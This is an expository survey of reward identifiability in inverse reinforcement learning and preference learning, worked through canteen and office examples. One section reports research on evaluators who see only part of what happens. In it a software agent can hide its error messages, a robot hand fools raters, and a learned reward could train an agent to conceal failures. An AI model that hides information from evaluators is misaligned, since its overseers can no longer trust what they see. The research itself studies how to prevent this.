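Copying a demonstrator requires knowing what he would do, and watching him doesn't show what he would do in states he never enters. Skalse and colleagues show that the rewards in those states can vary greatly, as long as entering them does not become attractive. Every action there then counts as a departure, since some admissible reward function penalises it. If a trainee porter ends up in a ward that the experienced porter never visits, the helper cannot approve any change that makes the trainee take any action there more often.

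All of this relies on the demonstrator being optimal. *Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory* (Çelikok, van de Meent and Oliehoek, 2024) describes a tired captain choosing between three ports worth 10, 5 and 1 to him, with a penalty of 100 for entering shark-infested water. The best port is within reach, but he knows that he is prone to steering errors, so he takes a more forgiving route to the second best. His true reward function is not in the admissible set, because under it a captain who steered perfectly would have gone to the best port. A helmsman acting on the admissible set would have to refuse the course to the best port even if he could steer it without error, because every reward function left in the set makes the captain's route optimal.

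### Demonstrators who fall short by a known amount

Poiani and colleagues ask whether less skilled demonstrators can help narrow the set. Their example is a racing team that can watch test drivers and juniors as well as its professionals. They assume that one demonstrator is optimal and that, for each of the others, the observer knows an upper limit ξ on how far that demonstrator falls short of the optimal one from any starting state.

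By the formula for J, a weaker demonstrator's shortfall is the sum of his departures' losses, each weighted by how often he makes that departure, and this sum must not exceed the limit ξ. If he always takes a certain action that the optimal demonstrator avoids, its loss is at most ξ. If he takes it only one time in ten, and is in that state only once, its loss can be as high as 10ξ. The observer learns nothing from the limit if the weaker demonstrator behaves exactly like the optimal one, or if ξ is at least 1/(1 − γ), since with rewards between 0 and 1 no shortfall can be larger than that. Poiani and colleagues conclude that demonstrators who behave differently from the optimal one and do nearly as well can shrink the set considerably, though estimating the set then takes more data.

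In the canteen, suppose a second man has the same tastes but always takes B, and the observer knows that he loses at most 0.1 in reward per lunch by doing so, on a scale from 0 to 1. Then R(A) − R(B) ≤ 0.1, which removes 85 percent of the admissible set by volume.

The limit does not remove any ordering. It excludes the rewards 1, 0 and 1 for A, B and C, but it leaves 1, 0.9 and 1, which rank the dishes in the same way. In general, scaling a reward function down reduces all its shortfalls in proportion, so any ordering that was admissible before remains admissible with smaller differences in reward. The unanimity rule depends only on rankings, so the colleague who brings lunch may do exactly what she could before.

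The consequence is more severe if no demonstrator is optimal, as in the setting of Kim and colleagues. If the limits on the demonstrators' shortfalls are all above zero, any reward function meets them once it is mixed with enough of a constant reward function. Adding demonstrators of this kind can keep shrinking the set of admissible reward functions, but it excludes no ordering, and the rule forbids every change that is worse under at least one reward function.

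A limit of exactly zero does make a difference, because the second man is then optimal too and B is as good as A. So does a limit relative to the man's range of likes and dislikes. Suppose the observer knows that B is worse than A by at most a tenth of the difference between the best dish and the worst. Unless the man is indifferent to all three, the worst dish must then be C, and C is at least ten times as far below A as B is. The range of possible orderings shrinks from 120 degrees to about 5. The colleague may now replace C with B, which was forbidden before, and may bring B up to ten more times for every C she leaves out. But she cannot learn this relative limit by watching the two men eat, because their choices would be the same if B were the worst dish.

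## What noisy choices and comparisons reveal

An agent who always takes the best action shows which action is best, but not by how much. An agent who sometimes takes a worse one can show more, if small mistakes are more common than large ones. Suppose the man in the canteen takes A on 60 percent of days, B on 30 percent and C on 10 percent. If he takes B more often than C because he likes it better, an observer can learn something from the shares about how much he likes each dish.

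### Turning rewards into odds

The usual behavioural models make the odds between two actions grow exponentially with the difference in their value. Skalse and colleagues define the Boltzmann-rational policy by

π(a | s) ∝ exp(adv(s, a)/τ),

where adv is the advantage of the action for an agent who acts optimally afterwards. The temperature τ sets the amount of noise. Near zero the agent almost always takes the best action, and at a very high temperature he picks almost at random.

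In the canteen every lunch leads to the same next day, so only the rewards matter. The odds are 2 to 1 for A against B and 3 to 1 for B against C, so R(A) − R(B) = τ ln 2 and R(B) − R(C) = τ ln 3. At temperature τ = 1 the gaps are 0.69 and 1.10, so if C is worth 0, B is worth 1.10 and A is worth 1.79. When he always took A, a 120-degree range of possible orderings remained, but these odds leave only one. An observer who doesn't know the temperature can still identify that ordering, as long as the same temperature applies to all his choices, because changing τ multiplies every gap by the same number.

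Now that the gaps are known, the colleague who brings his lunch can accept an arrangement she previously had to reject. Bringing A on 59 percent of days and C on 41 percent was ruled out in case he minded C and not B, but it is worth 1.06 per lunch, compared with 0.80 for the status quo. She can also choose better for him than he does, since his own choices are worth 1.40 per lunch on average and A every day would give him 1.79.

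A second model, maximum causal entropy, describes an agent who maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness. At each step the bonus is τ times the entropy of his choice, −Σ π(a | s) ln π(a | s), which is highest when all actions are equally likely. His policy is then

π(a | s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/τ), with V(s) = τ ln Σ exp(Q(s, a)/τ),

where Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γE[V(s′)] is the value of taking the action and then continuing in the same noisy way.

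The two models agree in the canteen, but they differ if the man must first choose between two doors. The left door leads to one dish, and the right door leads to three dishes that he likes exactly as much. A Boltzmann-rational man takes each door half the time, because the best lunch behind each is equally good. Maximum causal entropy adds τ ln 3 to the value of the three dishes, because it gives a bonus for the entropy of his choice among them. With γ = 0.9 and τ = 1, the odds for the right door are 3^0.9 to 1, so he takes it on 73 percent of days. An observer who assumed maximum causal entropy and saw him take each door equally often would conclude that he disliked something about the right door.

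### Every reward function behind a noisy policy

The second policy formula can be solved for the reward. Take logarithms, replace Q by R + γE[V(s′)] and rearrange:

R(s, a) = τ ln π(a | s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)].

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that V may be any function of the state. Each choice of V gives exactly one reward function that produces the observed policy, and every reward function that produces the policy comes from some V. They also show by counting why this is plausible. With n states and m actions, the reward function consists of nm numbers, but the policy supplies only n(m − 1), because the probabilities in each state add up to one. That leaves n free numbers, one per state, which are the values of V.

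The recipe for optimal demonstrators had the same form, with a loss L(s, a) in place of −τ ln π(a | s). That loss could be any non-negative number for each action the demonstrator avoided, but a noisy demonstrator's choice probabilities fix the term for every action. In the canteen, the values are 0.51 for A, 1.20 for B and 2.30 for C.

In a two-state example, a man at his desk goes to the kitchen with probability 0.8, and in the kitchen he is equally likely to stay or return. With τ = 1 and γ = 0.9, here are two of the reward functions that fit.

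| Action | V = 0 in both rooms | V = 0 at the desk, 10 in the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Desk: go to the kitchen | −0.22 | −9.22 |
| Desk: stay | −1.61 | −1.61 |
| Kitchen: stay | −0.69 | 0.31 |
| Kitchen: return | −0.69 | 9.31 |

The two columns differ only by potential shaping, with potential −V, even though the second seems to describe a man who hates going to the kitchen and loves leaving it. All the reward functions in the admissible set therefore rank policies in the same order. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) states as a theorem that, in a fixed environment with a fixed discount factor, every reward function that fits gives the same difference in value between any two policies from any given starting state. The simplest of these functions sets V to zero and uses the logarithm of the choice probability as the reward.

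This is the best case for the unanimity rule short of knowing the true reward function. If one admissible reward function ranks a change above the status quo, all of them do, so the rule is no stricter than maximising any one of them. The helper needs no further evidence about V unless the environment changes.

Econometricians knew this earlier, and Kang traces the result to a 2002 paper by Magnac and Thesmar. They are usually cited in that literature for removing the remaining freedom by assuming that the reward of one "anchor" action in each state is known. In a well-known model of bus maintenance, the anchor is replacing the engine, whose cost the analyst can look up. Skalse and colleagues proved the corresponding result for Boltzmann-rational demonstrators. They let rewards depend on the next state, which adds successor redistribution to the remaining freedom but doesn't affect the ordering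 either. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends identifiability theory for rewards from finite state and action spaces to very general ones, including continuous spaces, and also studies how fast estimates improve with data.

### Mistakes or moods

So far, B and C have counted as mistakes. Econometricians explain the same shares differently. In their model the man always takes what he most wants, but what he wants varies. Each day every dish gets a random bonus, drawn from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, and he takes the dish with the highest total. Kang proves that this model and maximum causal entropy lead to the same equations, so no one can tell them apart using only records of states and actions.

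The difference matters to a helper deciding whether to choose for him. If B and C are mistakes, giving him A every day raises his average from 1.40 to 1.79. If they reflect his mood, he takes B on days when he wants B. His own choices then average ln(6 + 3 + 1) = 2.30 per lunch, including the bonuses, and giving him A every day lowers that average by 0.51. The unanimity rule would approve the change in both cases because it compares policies by J, which leaves out the bonuses.

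A colleague who picks his lunch without knowing his mood can ignore this problem when she compares two of her own arrangements, because the bonuses average zero for any dish she picks without knowing them. The problem arises when she compares an arrangement with a status quo in which he chooses for himself.

### Comparing whole trajectories

Instead of watching someone act, an observer can show him two courses of events and ask which he prefers. A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions, and its return G is the discounted sum of its rewards. In the standard noisy model, the odds of choosing one trajectory over another are exp(difference in return/τ). Skalse and colleagues work out what unlimited comparisons of several kinds leave open. (None of them can say anything about steps that never occur.)

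| Evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons of stretches of any length, known temperature | Nothing |
| Noisy comparisons of complete trajectories, known temperature | Shaping with the same potential in every starting state |
| Comparisons of lotteries over complete trajectories | The same shaping, and positive scaling |
| Noiseless comparisons of complete trajectories | At least the same shaping and scaling, and sometimes much more |

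Comparisons between trajectory stretches reveal the most when the stretches can be any length, because the observer can then compare a single step with an empty stretch, which is worth zero. Comparisons between complete trajectories reveal only differences between returns, so the observer cannot detect an amount common to all the returns.

A person who sometimes errs reveals more than one who never does, because error-free comparisons give only the order of his preferences. If a man prefers dish A to dish B and dish B to dish C every time, B may be almost as good as A or almost as bad as C. Noisy comparisons also show how often he prefers each dish, and the model turns those frequencies into distances between the dishes' rewards.

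Lotteries can also reveal the distances between rewards. Say he can choose between B for certain and a lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. If his rewards for A, B and C are 1.79, 1.10 and 0, he is indifferent when p = 1.10/1.79 = 0.61, which means that B lies 61% of the way from C to A. This works without noise in his choices, but he must choose by expected reward. Since a policy is a lottery over trajectories, comparisons of lotteries give the helper the information she needs to determine the policy ordering.

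Longer trajectories can also help. If he prefers having B two days in a row to having A on the first day and C on the second, then 1.9 R(B) > R(A) + 0.9 R(C), so B's reward is more than halfway up from C's to A's. How much such comparisons reveal depends on which trajectories the environment allows. If he eats only one lunch, they reveal only the order of the rewards.

If the colleague knows only the order of the dishes, the unanimity rule permits a change to her arrangements if it raises the share of A or the combined share of A and B and lowers neither.

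| Share of A, B and C (status quo 20, 40, 40) | He always takes A | Noiseless order: A, B, C | Noisy choices: 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 0, 0 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| 60, 0, 40 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| 20, 80, 0 | No | Permitted | Permitted |
| 59, 0, 41 | No | No | Permitted |
| 40, 0, 60 | No | No | No |

### Reward models for language models

Developers of language models rely on noisy comparisons on a large scale. As *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) describes the standard approach, they collect people's choices between pairs of responses, fit a reward model to them, and then train the language model to score well on it by reinforcement learning. The link between choices and rewards is the Bradley-Terry model, under which a person who sees the prompt x prefers response y₁ to y₀ with probability

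σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₀)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ).

This is the noisy comparison above with a temperature of 1. Training the reward model therefore amounts to logistic regression on reward differences, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts it. The raw score has no absolute meaning, because adding the same number to the scores of all responses to one prompt leaves every probability unchanged. Such a shift is harmless if the model does not choose its prompts, because every policy then gains the same amount, as with shaping.

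*ResponseRank* (2025) adds a condition from the classical theory that scores are comparable only between items connected by a chain of comparisons. If people compare poems only with poems and programs only with programs, the data don't determine whether a poem with a score of 3 is better than a program with a score of 2.

A harder problem arises when a change to a language model makes some answers better and others worse. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, imagine one model that corrects a dangerous medical error in one answer and another that improves the style of two other answers. The second model wins two of the three comparisons, though the first does far more good. They prove that no algorithm given only which response is better can always pick the model that the developer would prefer. Such conflicts are not rare. In one training run with a common comparison-based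 method, they found that loss had risen since the start on 27 percent of the test prompts they tracked.

Given such data, the unanimity rule would forbid every trade-off between prompts, because some admissible reward function would make the one prompt with a worse answer matter more than all the others together.

The Bradley-Terry model seems to show how much better one option is than another, because it infers the difference from how often people choose each one. Whitfill and Slocum object that people would choose a text without an obvious spelling mistake almost every time, and would choose sound medical advice over dangerous advice about as often, even though the medical choice matters far more. Most datasets also contain only one comparison for each pair, so they don't show how often people would choose each option.

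### How much depends on the shape of the noise

All the distances so far assume that the odds of choosing the better dish grow exponentially with the difference in reward, which nobody has observed. Skalse and colleagues say that their results for noisy comparisons rely on this assumption. To see how much the distances depend on it, suppose the man chooses A over a fourth dish, D, 90 percent of the time, and A over a fifth, E, 99.9 percent of the time. Here is how far D and E fall below A under three noise curves, each of which looks like a symmetric hump, measured in each curve's natural units.

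| Noise in the comparison | D below A | E below A | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.28 | 3.09 | 2.4 |
| Logistic (Bradley-Terry) | 2.20 | 6.91 | 3.1 |
| Cauchy, with heavy tails | 3.08 | 318 | 103 |

A helper now considers replacing D with a lottery that gives A nine times in ten and E otherwise. She may do so if E is less than ten times as far below A as D is. This condition holds under the first two curves but not the third, although the man's choices are the same in every row.

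Noisy choices may not reveal even which of two dishes the man prefers. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018) note in *Time Will Tell* that such choices reveal nothing about preferences without assumptions about the noise, a fact they call well known but rarely stated. Suppose A seems better to him than B by 1 on 70 percent of days and worse by 4 on the other 30 percent. He chooses A on most days, but on average he values it at 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5 relative to B. An observer who assumes symmetric noise would wrongly conclude that he prefers A.

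A single noisy policy cannot expose a wrong assumption of this kind. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* notes that any policy that gives every action some probability fits the maximum-entropy model under some reward function. Comparisons offer a partial test. Under Bradley-Terry, the log-odds of preferring one option to another equal the difference in their rewards, so the log-odds for A over B, B over C and C over A must sum to zero.

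Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, applied this test to Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two language models. In 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models, 4.2 percent of the log odds could not be reproduced by any set of scores. Chance alone would produce 2.5 percent on average and would reach 4.2 percent less than one time in a hundred. The misfit is small, and it weakens when ties count as half a win for each side. The test rejects only the combination of a single score and logistic noise. With normal noise, the log odds would not add up to zero either, even if everyone had the same ordinary reward function.

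Xing attributes the noise in comparisons to attention. In his model, the log odds of choosing one answer over another are η + βΔ, where Δ is the true difference in reward, β measures how well the person can perceive it, and η is a default, such as a liking for the first answer shown. An even split may mean that the two answers are equally good, or that one contains an error that is hard to spot.

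Uneven attention can reverse the inferred ranking of two items. Suppose A, B and C are worth 2, 1 and 0, and the log odds of choosing the better item are 0.1 for A against B, 0.1 for A against C, and 0.5 for B against C. The majority chooses the better item in every pair. But with C fixed at 0, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives A about 0.27 and B about 0.33, because the higher log odds for B against C raise B's score.

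How much of the admissible set remains depends on what the observer may assume about β and η. If both can differ from pair to pair, Xing shows that every reward function fits the data. If there are no defaults and only β varies, the majority in each comparison still shows which item is better, but not by how much. Noisy comparisons then reveal no more than noiseless ones, so the colleague in the canteen is left with the middle column of her table.

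Other measurements can replace some of the assumptions. People usually decide faster when the difference in value is large, and Alós-Ferrer and colleagues use this to recover preferences without any assumption about the shape of the noise. They show that if, for every time limit, the man has chosen A within that limit at least as often as B, then he values A at least as highly as B. In the example with 70 and 30 percent, he would quickly choose B on days when A seems much worse, so the condition would fail and the observer would draw no conclusion instead of a wrong one. In exchange, she must assume that a larger difference always means a faster choice.

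Response times also contain some information about the size of the difference between two options. Xing analysed 31,854 choices by 25 people who had to say which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. One choice carried 0.0001 bits of information about the size of the difference, and the response time carried 0.035 bits. Average response times fell from 2.2 seconds for ties to 1.4 seconds for the largest difference. However, this task has a correct answer that the experimenter knows, and it is not yet known how well response times work for opinions about essays.

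Whitfill and Slocum ask labellers for the distance directly. For over 25,000 pairs of responses, their five labellers stated how much they would pay to replace one with the other, which took roughly 6 to 10 percent longer than choosing. A model trained on these amounts predicted further ones with 56 percent less squared error than a model trained on choices, which is partly to be expected when the test is to predict amounts of money. The amounts were also more tightly bunched than a logistic curve, which Whitfill and Slocum count against Bradley-Terry. But Bradley-Terry assumes a logistic curve for the noise in each comparison, not for the spread of values across different comparisons, so this is weaker evidence than it seems.

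### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

A judgement can differ from the reward behind it because the evaluator sees only part of what happened, as well as because of noise. In a simulation from 2017, people who rated videos of a robot hand sometimes thought it was grasping a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball, and they rewarded it. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study what can be learned from an evaluator who sees an observation o instead of the full trajectory.

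They assume that the evaluator forms a belief, a probability B(trajectory | o) for each trajectory that might lie behind o, and rates o by the average return under that belief. The choices between observations then follow the usual noisy rule. If the evaluator sees everything, unlimited comparisons fix the return of every trajectory up to a constant. Otherwise, even an observer who knows the evaluator's beliefs exactly can find the return function only up to

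G + G′ + c,

where c is a constant and G′ is any return function that some reward function could produce and whose average under the evaluator's belief is zero for every observation.

One of their examples is a software agent that installs a program and can send error messages where nobody will read them. If the installation succeeds, the evaluator sees the same log whether or not the agent had switched the messages off. Suppose she thinks it left them on in nine such cases out of ten. Her feedback then fixes only a weighted average, and all of these fit:

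| Success with messages on | Success with messages off | Average under her belief |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 10 | −40 | 5 |
| −45 | 455 | 5 |

This resembles successor redistribution, which also moves reward between outcomes while keeping an average fixed. Successor redistribution was harmless because the environment fixed the odds. In this case, only the evaluator's belief is fixed, at nine to one. The agent decides how often it actually switches the messages off, and an agent trained on the last row would do so every time.

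With this kind of ambiguity, and if nothing bounds the rewards, the unanimity rule permits only changes that leave the expected value of G′ exactly as it was. The admissible set contains the sum of the true return function and any positive or negative multiple of G′, so a change that raises or lowers the expected value of G′ is bad under a large enough multiple of the opposite sign. In the example, each additional success with the messages off would have to come with nine additional successes with the messages on. An agent that learned to install the program more often, always with the messages on, would fail the test because of reward functions like the one in the last row.

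The ambiguity does not arise in a second example, where the agent can install a package quietly or with a long log that the evaluator would prefer not to read. Lang and colleagues find that zero is the only G′ that meets both conditions in this example, because returns must be sums of rewards for individual states. They also prove that when the ambiguity is absent, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred returns.

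Lang and colleagues tested both examples with simulated evaluators, in four cases. Standard training, which assumes the evaluator has seen everything, missed the best policy in all four. Training that accounted for the evaluator's beliefs found it in three. In one of those three, the theory still predicted an ambiguity, and Lang and colleagues attributed the success to luck.

No real evaluator has a probability for every possible sequence of states in a computer. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) therefore describes an evaluator's beliefs by features, such as whether the program is installed and whether the agent hid the error messages. Each feature has a strength and a reward, and the return is the sum of their products. Suppose an evaluator who reads an ordinary success log believes in the first feature with strength 1 and in the second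 with strength 0.1. The difference between her rating of this log and her rating of one that shows no installation is r₁ + 0.1r₂, where r₁ and r₂ are the features' rewards. If she also rates a log that plainly shows the hiding, the same comparison gives r₁ + r₂, and the two differences together determine both rewards.

In general, the ambiguity disappears when her beliefs across all observations span the combinations of features that can occur. She need not see every trajectory or judge every one correctly, but the observer must know what she believed when she was wrong. Lang and Forré relax this requirement too, allowing the observer to use a model with different features if it can represent every return function and every pattern of feedback that the true model allows, and leaves no ambiguity of its own. They suggest building such a model from the internal representations of a large AI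 model, but have not yet tried it.

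## Using learned rewards in a changed environment

An assistant who stays in the environment where she watched an optimal demonstrator can simply copy him. Inferred rewards ought to be useful elsewhere, where she has no behaviour to copy. Skalse and Abate study two such cases, one where the transition dynamics change and one where the assistant plans with a different discount factor from the demonstrator's. In both cases, reward functions that gave the same policy ordering before the change can give different orderings after it.

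The effect of changing the environment is clearest when the demonstrator is noisy and his temperature is known. All the admissible reward functions then rank policies in the same order in the original environment, so any difference between their rankings in the new environment must come from the change.

### When the odds change

A man goes to the office kitchen on 73 percent of afternoons and stays at his desk on the rest. At a temperature of 1, those odds mean that going is worth 1 more than staying, so let staying be worth 0. Half the time he finds a colleague in the kitchen. Call his reward m + k when the colleague is there and m − k when the kitchen is empty. On average he gets

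0.5(m + k) + 0.5(m − k) = m.

We can infer from his choices that m = 1, but we learn nothing about k. If k = 3, he enjoys company (his reward is 4 with a colleague and −2 without), and if k = −3, he prefers to be alone.

Then the firm hires more people, and the chance of meeting someone rises to 0.6. The trip is now worth

0.6(m + k) + 0.4(m − k) = m + 0.2k.

The assistant is considering whether to remind him to go every afternoon. If k lies between −3 and 3, the trip is worth between 0.4 and 1.6, and every admissible reward function favours the reminder. If k can be anything from −10 to 10, the trip is worth between −1 and 3. The reward functions with k below −5 rank staying above going, so the unanimity rule blocks the reminder.

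Skalse and Abate give an example in which the preferences reverse completely. An agent moves on a grid that wraps around at the edges. In training the floor is slippery, so a step to the right is equally likely to end one square to the right, up and to the right, or down and to the right, and the other directions work the same way. One reward function that fits their description gives 1 for any move that ends further right and −1 for any that ends further left. Another gives −1 for a move straight right and 2 for each diagonal move to the right, with the signs reversed for moves to the left. On the slippery floor, stepping right earns 1 on average under both, since (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1. On a dry floor, where every step goes straight, going right earns more than going left under the first reward function but less under the second.

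This works for any action whose next-state probabilities change. The rewards for its possible next states must satisfy one equation to match the old average and a second to give the new average any chosen value. The two equations always have a solution because two different lists of probabilities are never multiples of each other. In the kitchen, a new average of −1 requires k = −10. If the chance of company had risen only to 0.501, the same average would require k = −1,000.

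### When the discount factor changes

Potential shaping causes no trouble when only the dynamics change, provided that the potential of the next state enters the reward directly. It depends on the discount factor, however. Suppose the observer learned a reward function at discount factor γ₁, and it contains the shaping term γ₁Φ(s′) − Φ(s). A helper who plans with γ₂ can split this term in two:

γ₁Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γ₂Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(s′).

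The part in square brackets is ordinary shaping at γ₂ and does not affect the ordering. The remaining term adds a reward of (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(s′) each time the agent enters s′. Since Φ can be any function of the state, this term can favour any state over any other.

Skalse and Abate illustrate this with an agent that can go from s₀ to s₂ directly or through s₁. Suppose one reward function gives 1 for the direct route and nothing for the detour, and a second differs only by adding 18 to the first leg of the detour and subtracting 20 from the second leg. With a discount factor of 0.9, the detour is still worth 18 − 0.9 × 20 = 0 under the second function, so an observer couldn't tell from the agent's behaviour which function it has. With a discount factor of 0.8, the detour is worth 18 − 0.8 × 20 = 2 under the second function, which is more than the direct route earns.

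The same thing happens to the man who went from his desk to the kitchen with probability 0.8 and, once there, was equally likely to stay or return. One of the reward functions that fitted his behaviour at γ = 0.9 had V = 0 in both rooms, and another had V = 0 at the desk and V = 10 in the kitchen. Here is how much better it is to go from the desk to the kitchen and stay there than never to leave the desk.

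| Discount factor in use | V = 0 in both rooms | V = 10 in the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9.63 | 9.63 |
| 0.8 | 5.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.7 | 3.52 | −3.14 |

At 0.9 the two columns are equal, as they must be. At 0.7 they disagree about where he should spend his time.

### From identical orderings to opposite ones

Skalse and Abate formalise both effects as theorems about STARC distance, which is 0 when two reward functions order policies the same way and 1 when they order them oppositely. The first theorem applies to every behavioural model in which successor redistribution leaves behaviour unchanged, including the optimal, Boltzmann-rational and maximum-entropy models. If the new dynamics differ from the old ones, even for a single action in a single state, then the admissible set has a diameter of 1 under the new dynamics, whatever the demonstrator did. This means that it contains pairs of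 reward functions whose distance is arbitrarily close to 1. For the Boltzmann-rational and maximum-entropy models, the diameter was 0 in the original environment.

The second theorem gives the same result for a changed discount factor, for behavioural models in which potential shaping leaves behaviour unchanged. Its only other condition is that in at least one state the choice of action affects where the agent goes next. The canteen doesn't meet this condition, because every lunch leads to the same next day. The man never has to choose between a smaller reward now and a larger one later, so the discount factor doesn't affect which dish is best.

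The proof starts from any admissible reward function and adds a multiple of another function that had no effect in the old environment but has one in the new. A large multiple outweighs the original rewards, in one direction if it is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative. In the kitchen, a man with k = 1,000 cares about hardly anything except company, and one with k = −1,000 cares about hardly anything except being alone.

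The unanimity rule can still permit some changes of policy when the diameter is 1. For a noisy demonstrator and changed dynamics, the formula for J shows exactly which ones. The new average reward of each affected action can be any number, so a proposal that changes how often it uses an affected action ranks lower under some admissible reward function. The proposal must therefore leave the discounted frequency of every affected action unchanged. All admissible reward functions rank the proposals that meet this condition in the same way, and the rule permits any that rank higher. The assistant may no longer interfere with the man's trips to the kitchen, but she can still help with something else if her help doesn't change the number or timing of the trips.

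A changed discount factor has a similar effect. The agent receives the extra reward when it arrives in a state, so a proposal must not change the discounted frequency with which the agent visits each state, although it may change what the agent does in those states.

The first theorem need not apply to other kinds of evidence. Skalse and colleagues show that if a quantity leaves something about the reward function open, anything computed from it does too. The long-run values of actions leave successor redistribution open, so any policy that depends only on those values also leaves it open. Comparisons between complete trajectories do not have this limitation, because the man can say whether he prefers an afternoon with a colleague to one without. If the temperature is known, his noisy answers determine k. The assistant can therefore learn from such questions what she could not learn from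 years of watching, unless the new environment contains steps that never occurred in the old one.

### Limits on the size of rewards

The diameter reaches 1 only because k has no limit. Suppose the assistant knows a limit on how good or bad any single outcome can be for the man. With m = 1, a limit of 4 restricts k to between −3 and 3.

| Limit on any single reward | Range of k | Worth of the trip at 0.6 | Highest chance of company at which no one admissible reward function ranks going lower |
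|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −3 to 3 | 0.4 to 1.6 | 0.67 |
| 6 | −5 to 5 | 0 to 2 | 0.60 |
| 11 | −10 to 10 | −1 to 3 | 0.55 |

With a limit, small changes in the odds are harmless, and a tighter limit lets the assistant tolerate larger changes. She has to learn the limit some other way, because watching him gives no information about it.

A limit helps only if the evidence also fixes the scale of the rewards. Here the known temperature fixes it by setting m to 1. If the man were an optimal demonstrator who went to the kitchen every day, the assistant would know only that m is positive. Scaling any reward function down far enough would then bring it under the limit without changing its ordering, so the unanimity rule would be as strict as it was without the limit.

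A helper who wants to minimise her greatest possible loss needs limits on the reward for a different reason. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, point out that without limits this loss is infinite for every policy in the new environment, so it gives her no basis for choosing between them. An earlier method restricted rewards to between −1 and 1, but they object that the bias this choice introduces is unclear. They prefer to average over a bounded part of the admissible set. Because the expected return J is linear in the reward R, this amounts to planning with the average reward function.

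The three approaches lead to different choices about the kitchen when k can be anything from −10 to 10. Unanimity keeps the status quo. Averaging over the range gives k = 0, so the trip is worth 1 and the man should go every afternoon, although he would be better off at his desk for a quarter of the values in the range. Minimising the greatest possible loss means going on three afternoons in four, so that he loses at most 0.75 per afternoon.

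Skalse and Abate's theorems describe the most distant members of the admissible set, which may be very improbable. Skalse and Abate also sketch a probabilistic version, in which the true reward function is probably simple, or probably zero for most steps, and the algorithm looks for such a reward function. This could justify confidence in a learned reward function, but it would not satisfy the unanimity rule, under which an improbable reward function can block a change just as a probable one can.

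### Rewards that depend only on the state and the action

Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their theorem about changed dynamics no longer applies if the reward for an action is the same wherever the action leads, because there is then nothing to redistribute. In the kitchen, this assumption sets k to zero. But it also means that the man does not care whom he meets, which may be false.

The assistant could try to avoid the problem by treating "in the kitchen with a colleague" and "in the kitchen alone" as separate states, each with its own rewards. The ambiguity then returns through potential shaping. In the rewards that fit a noisy policy, the shaping term V(s) − γE[V(s′)] averages over next states with the old dynamics. Under the new dynamics it no longer cancels, and each action has an extra reward of

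γ(E_new[V(s′)] − E_old[V(s′)]).

Suppose that each afternoon the man first chooses whether to stay at his desk or go to the kitchen, then spends the rest of the afternoon at his desk, in the kitchen with a colleague, or in the kitchen alone. When the chance of company rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the value of going changes by 0.1γ times the difference between V with a colleague and V alone in the kitchen. At γ = 0.9, staying becomes better than going if V is more than 11.1 lower with a colleague than alone. His behaviour does not restrict V, so either choice could be better under the learned reward.

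But the ambiguity is smaller than before. With ten states and four actions, a policy's discounted frequencies can vary in 30 independent directions. If rewards may depend on the next state and all 40 state-action pairs have new dynamics, the unanimity rule permits no change to any of the 40 frequencies. If rewards depend only on the state and the action, the only free numbers are the ten values of V, and adding the same amount to all of them makes no difference, so they impose at most nine conditions on a proposal. This leaves at least 21 directions in which the admissible reward functions agree completely, provided that the status quo gives every action some probability.

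Stronger assumptions can rule out more reward functions, but they help only if the true reward function satisfies them. Skalse and Abate mention allowing only reward functions that reward a single transition, no two of which differ by shaping. Another option is to assume that rewards depend only on the state, but the behaviour of the man with the desk and the kitchen shows that his do not. He can choose between the same two destinations from either room, so if only the rooms mattered, his odds of ending up in the kitchen would be the same from both. They are 4 to 1 from the desk and even from the kitchen.

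### Guarantees for small changes

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a reward function learned from one noisy demonstrator does carry over to sufficiently similar dynamics. They assume that rewards depend only on the state and the action and come from a bounded set. Let D be the greatest distance between two reward functions in that set. They measure the difference between two environments by an angle θ, the largest of the principal angles between their sets of shaping transformations. (Principal angles extend the angle between two lines or planes to spaces with more dimensions.) With perfect data, the best policy for the learned reward function loses at most

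2D² sin²θ / η

in the new environment, measured by the true reward function plus the bonus for randomness. The constant η depends on the type and amount of noise.

When the dynamics change slightly, θ is small. If the door between the man's desk and the kitchen sticks on one attempt in ten and leaves him where he was, θ is about 2 degrees. If it sticks on every second attempt, θ is about 12 degrees. Two reward functions that differed only by shaping in the old environment differ by at most D sin θ once we remove the new environment's shaping. With D = 20, this bound is 0.7 when the door sticks on one attempt in ten and 4.3 when it sticks on every second attempt.

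Doubling D quadruples the possible loss, and the guarantee holds only if D is bounded. The guarantee therefore does not contradict Skalse and Abate, who allow rewards of any size that depend on the next state.

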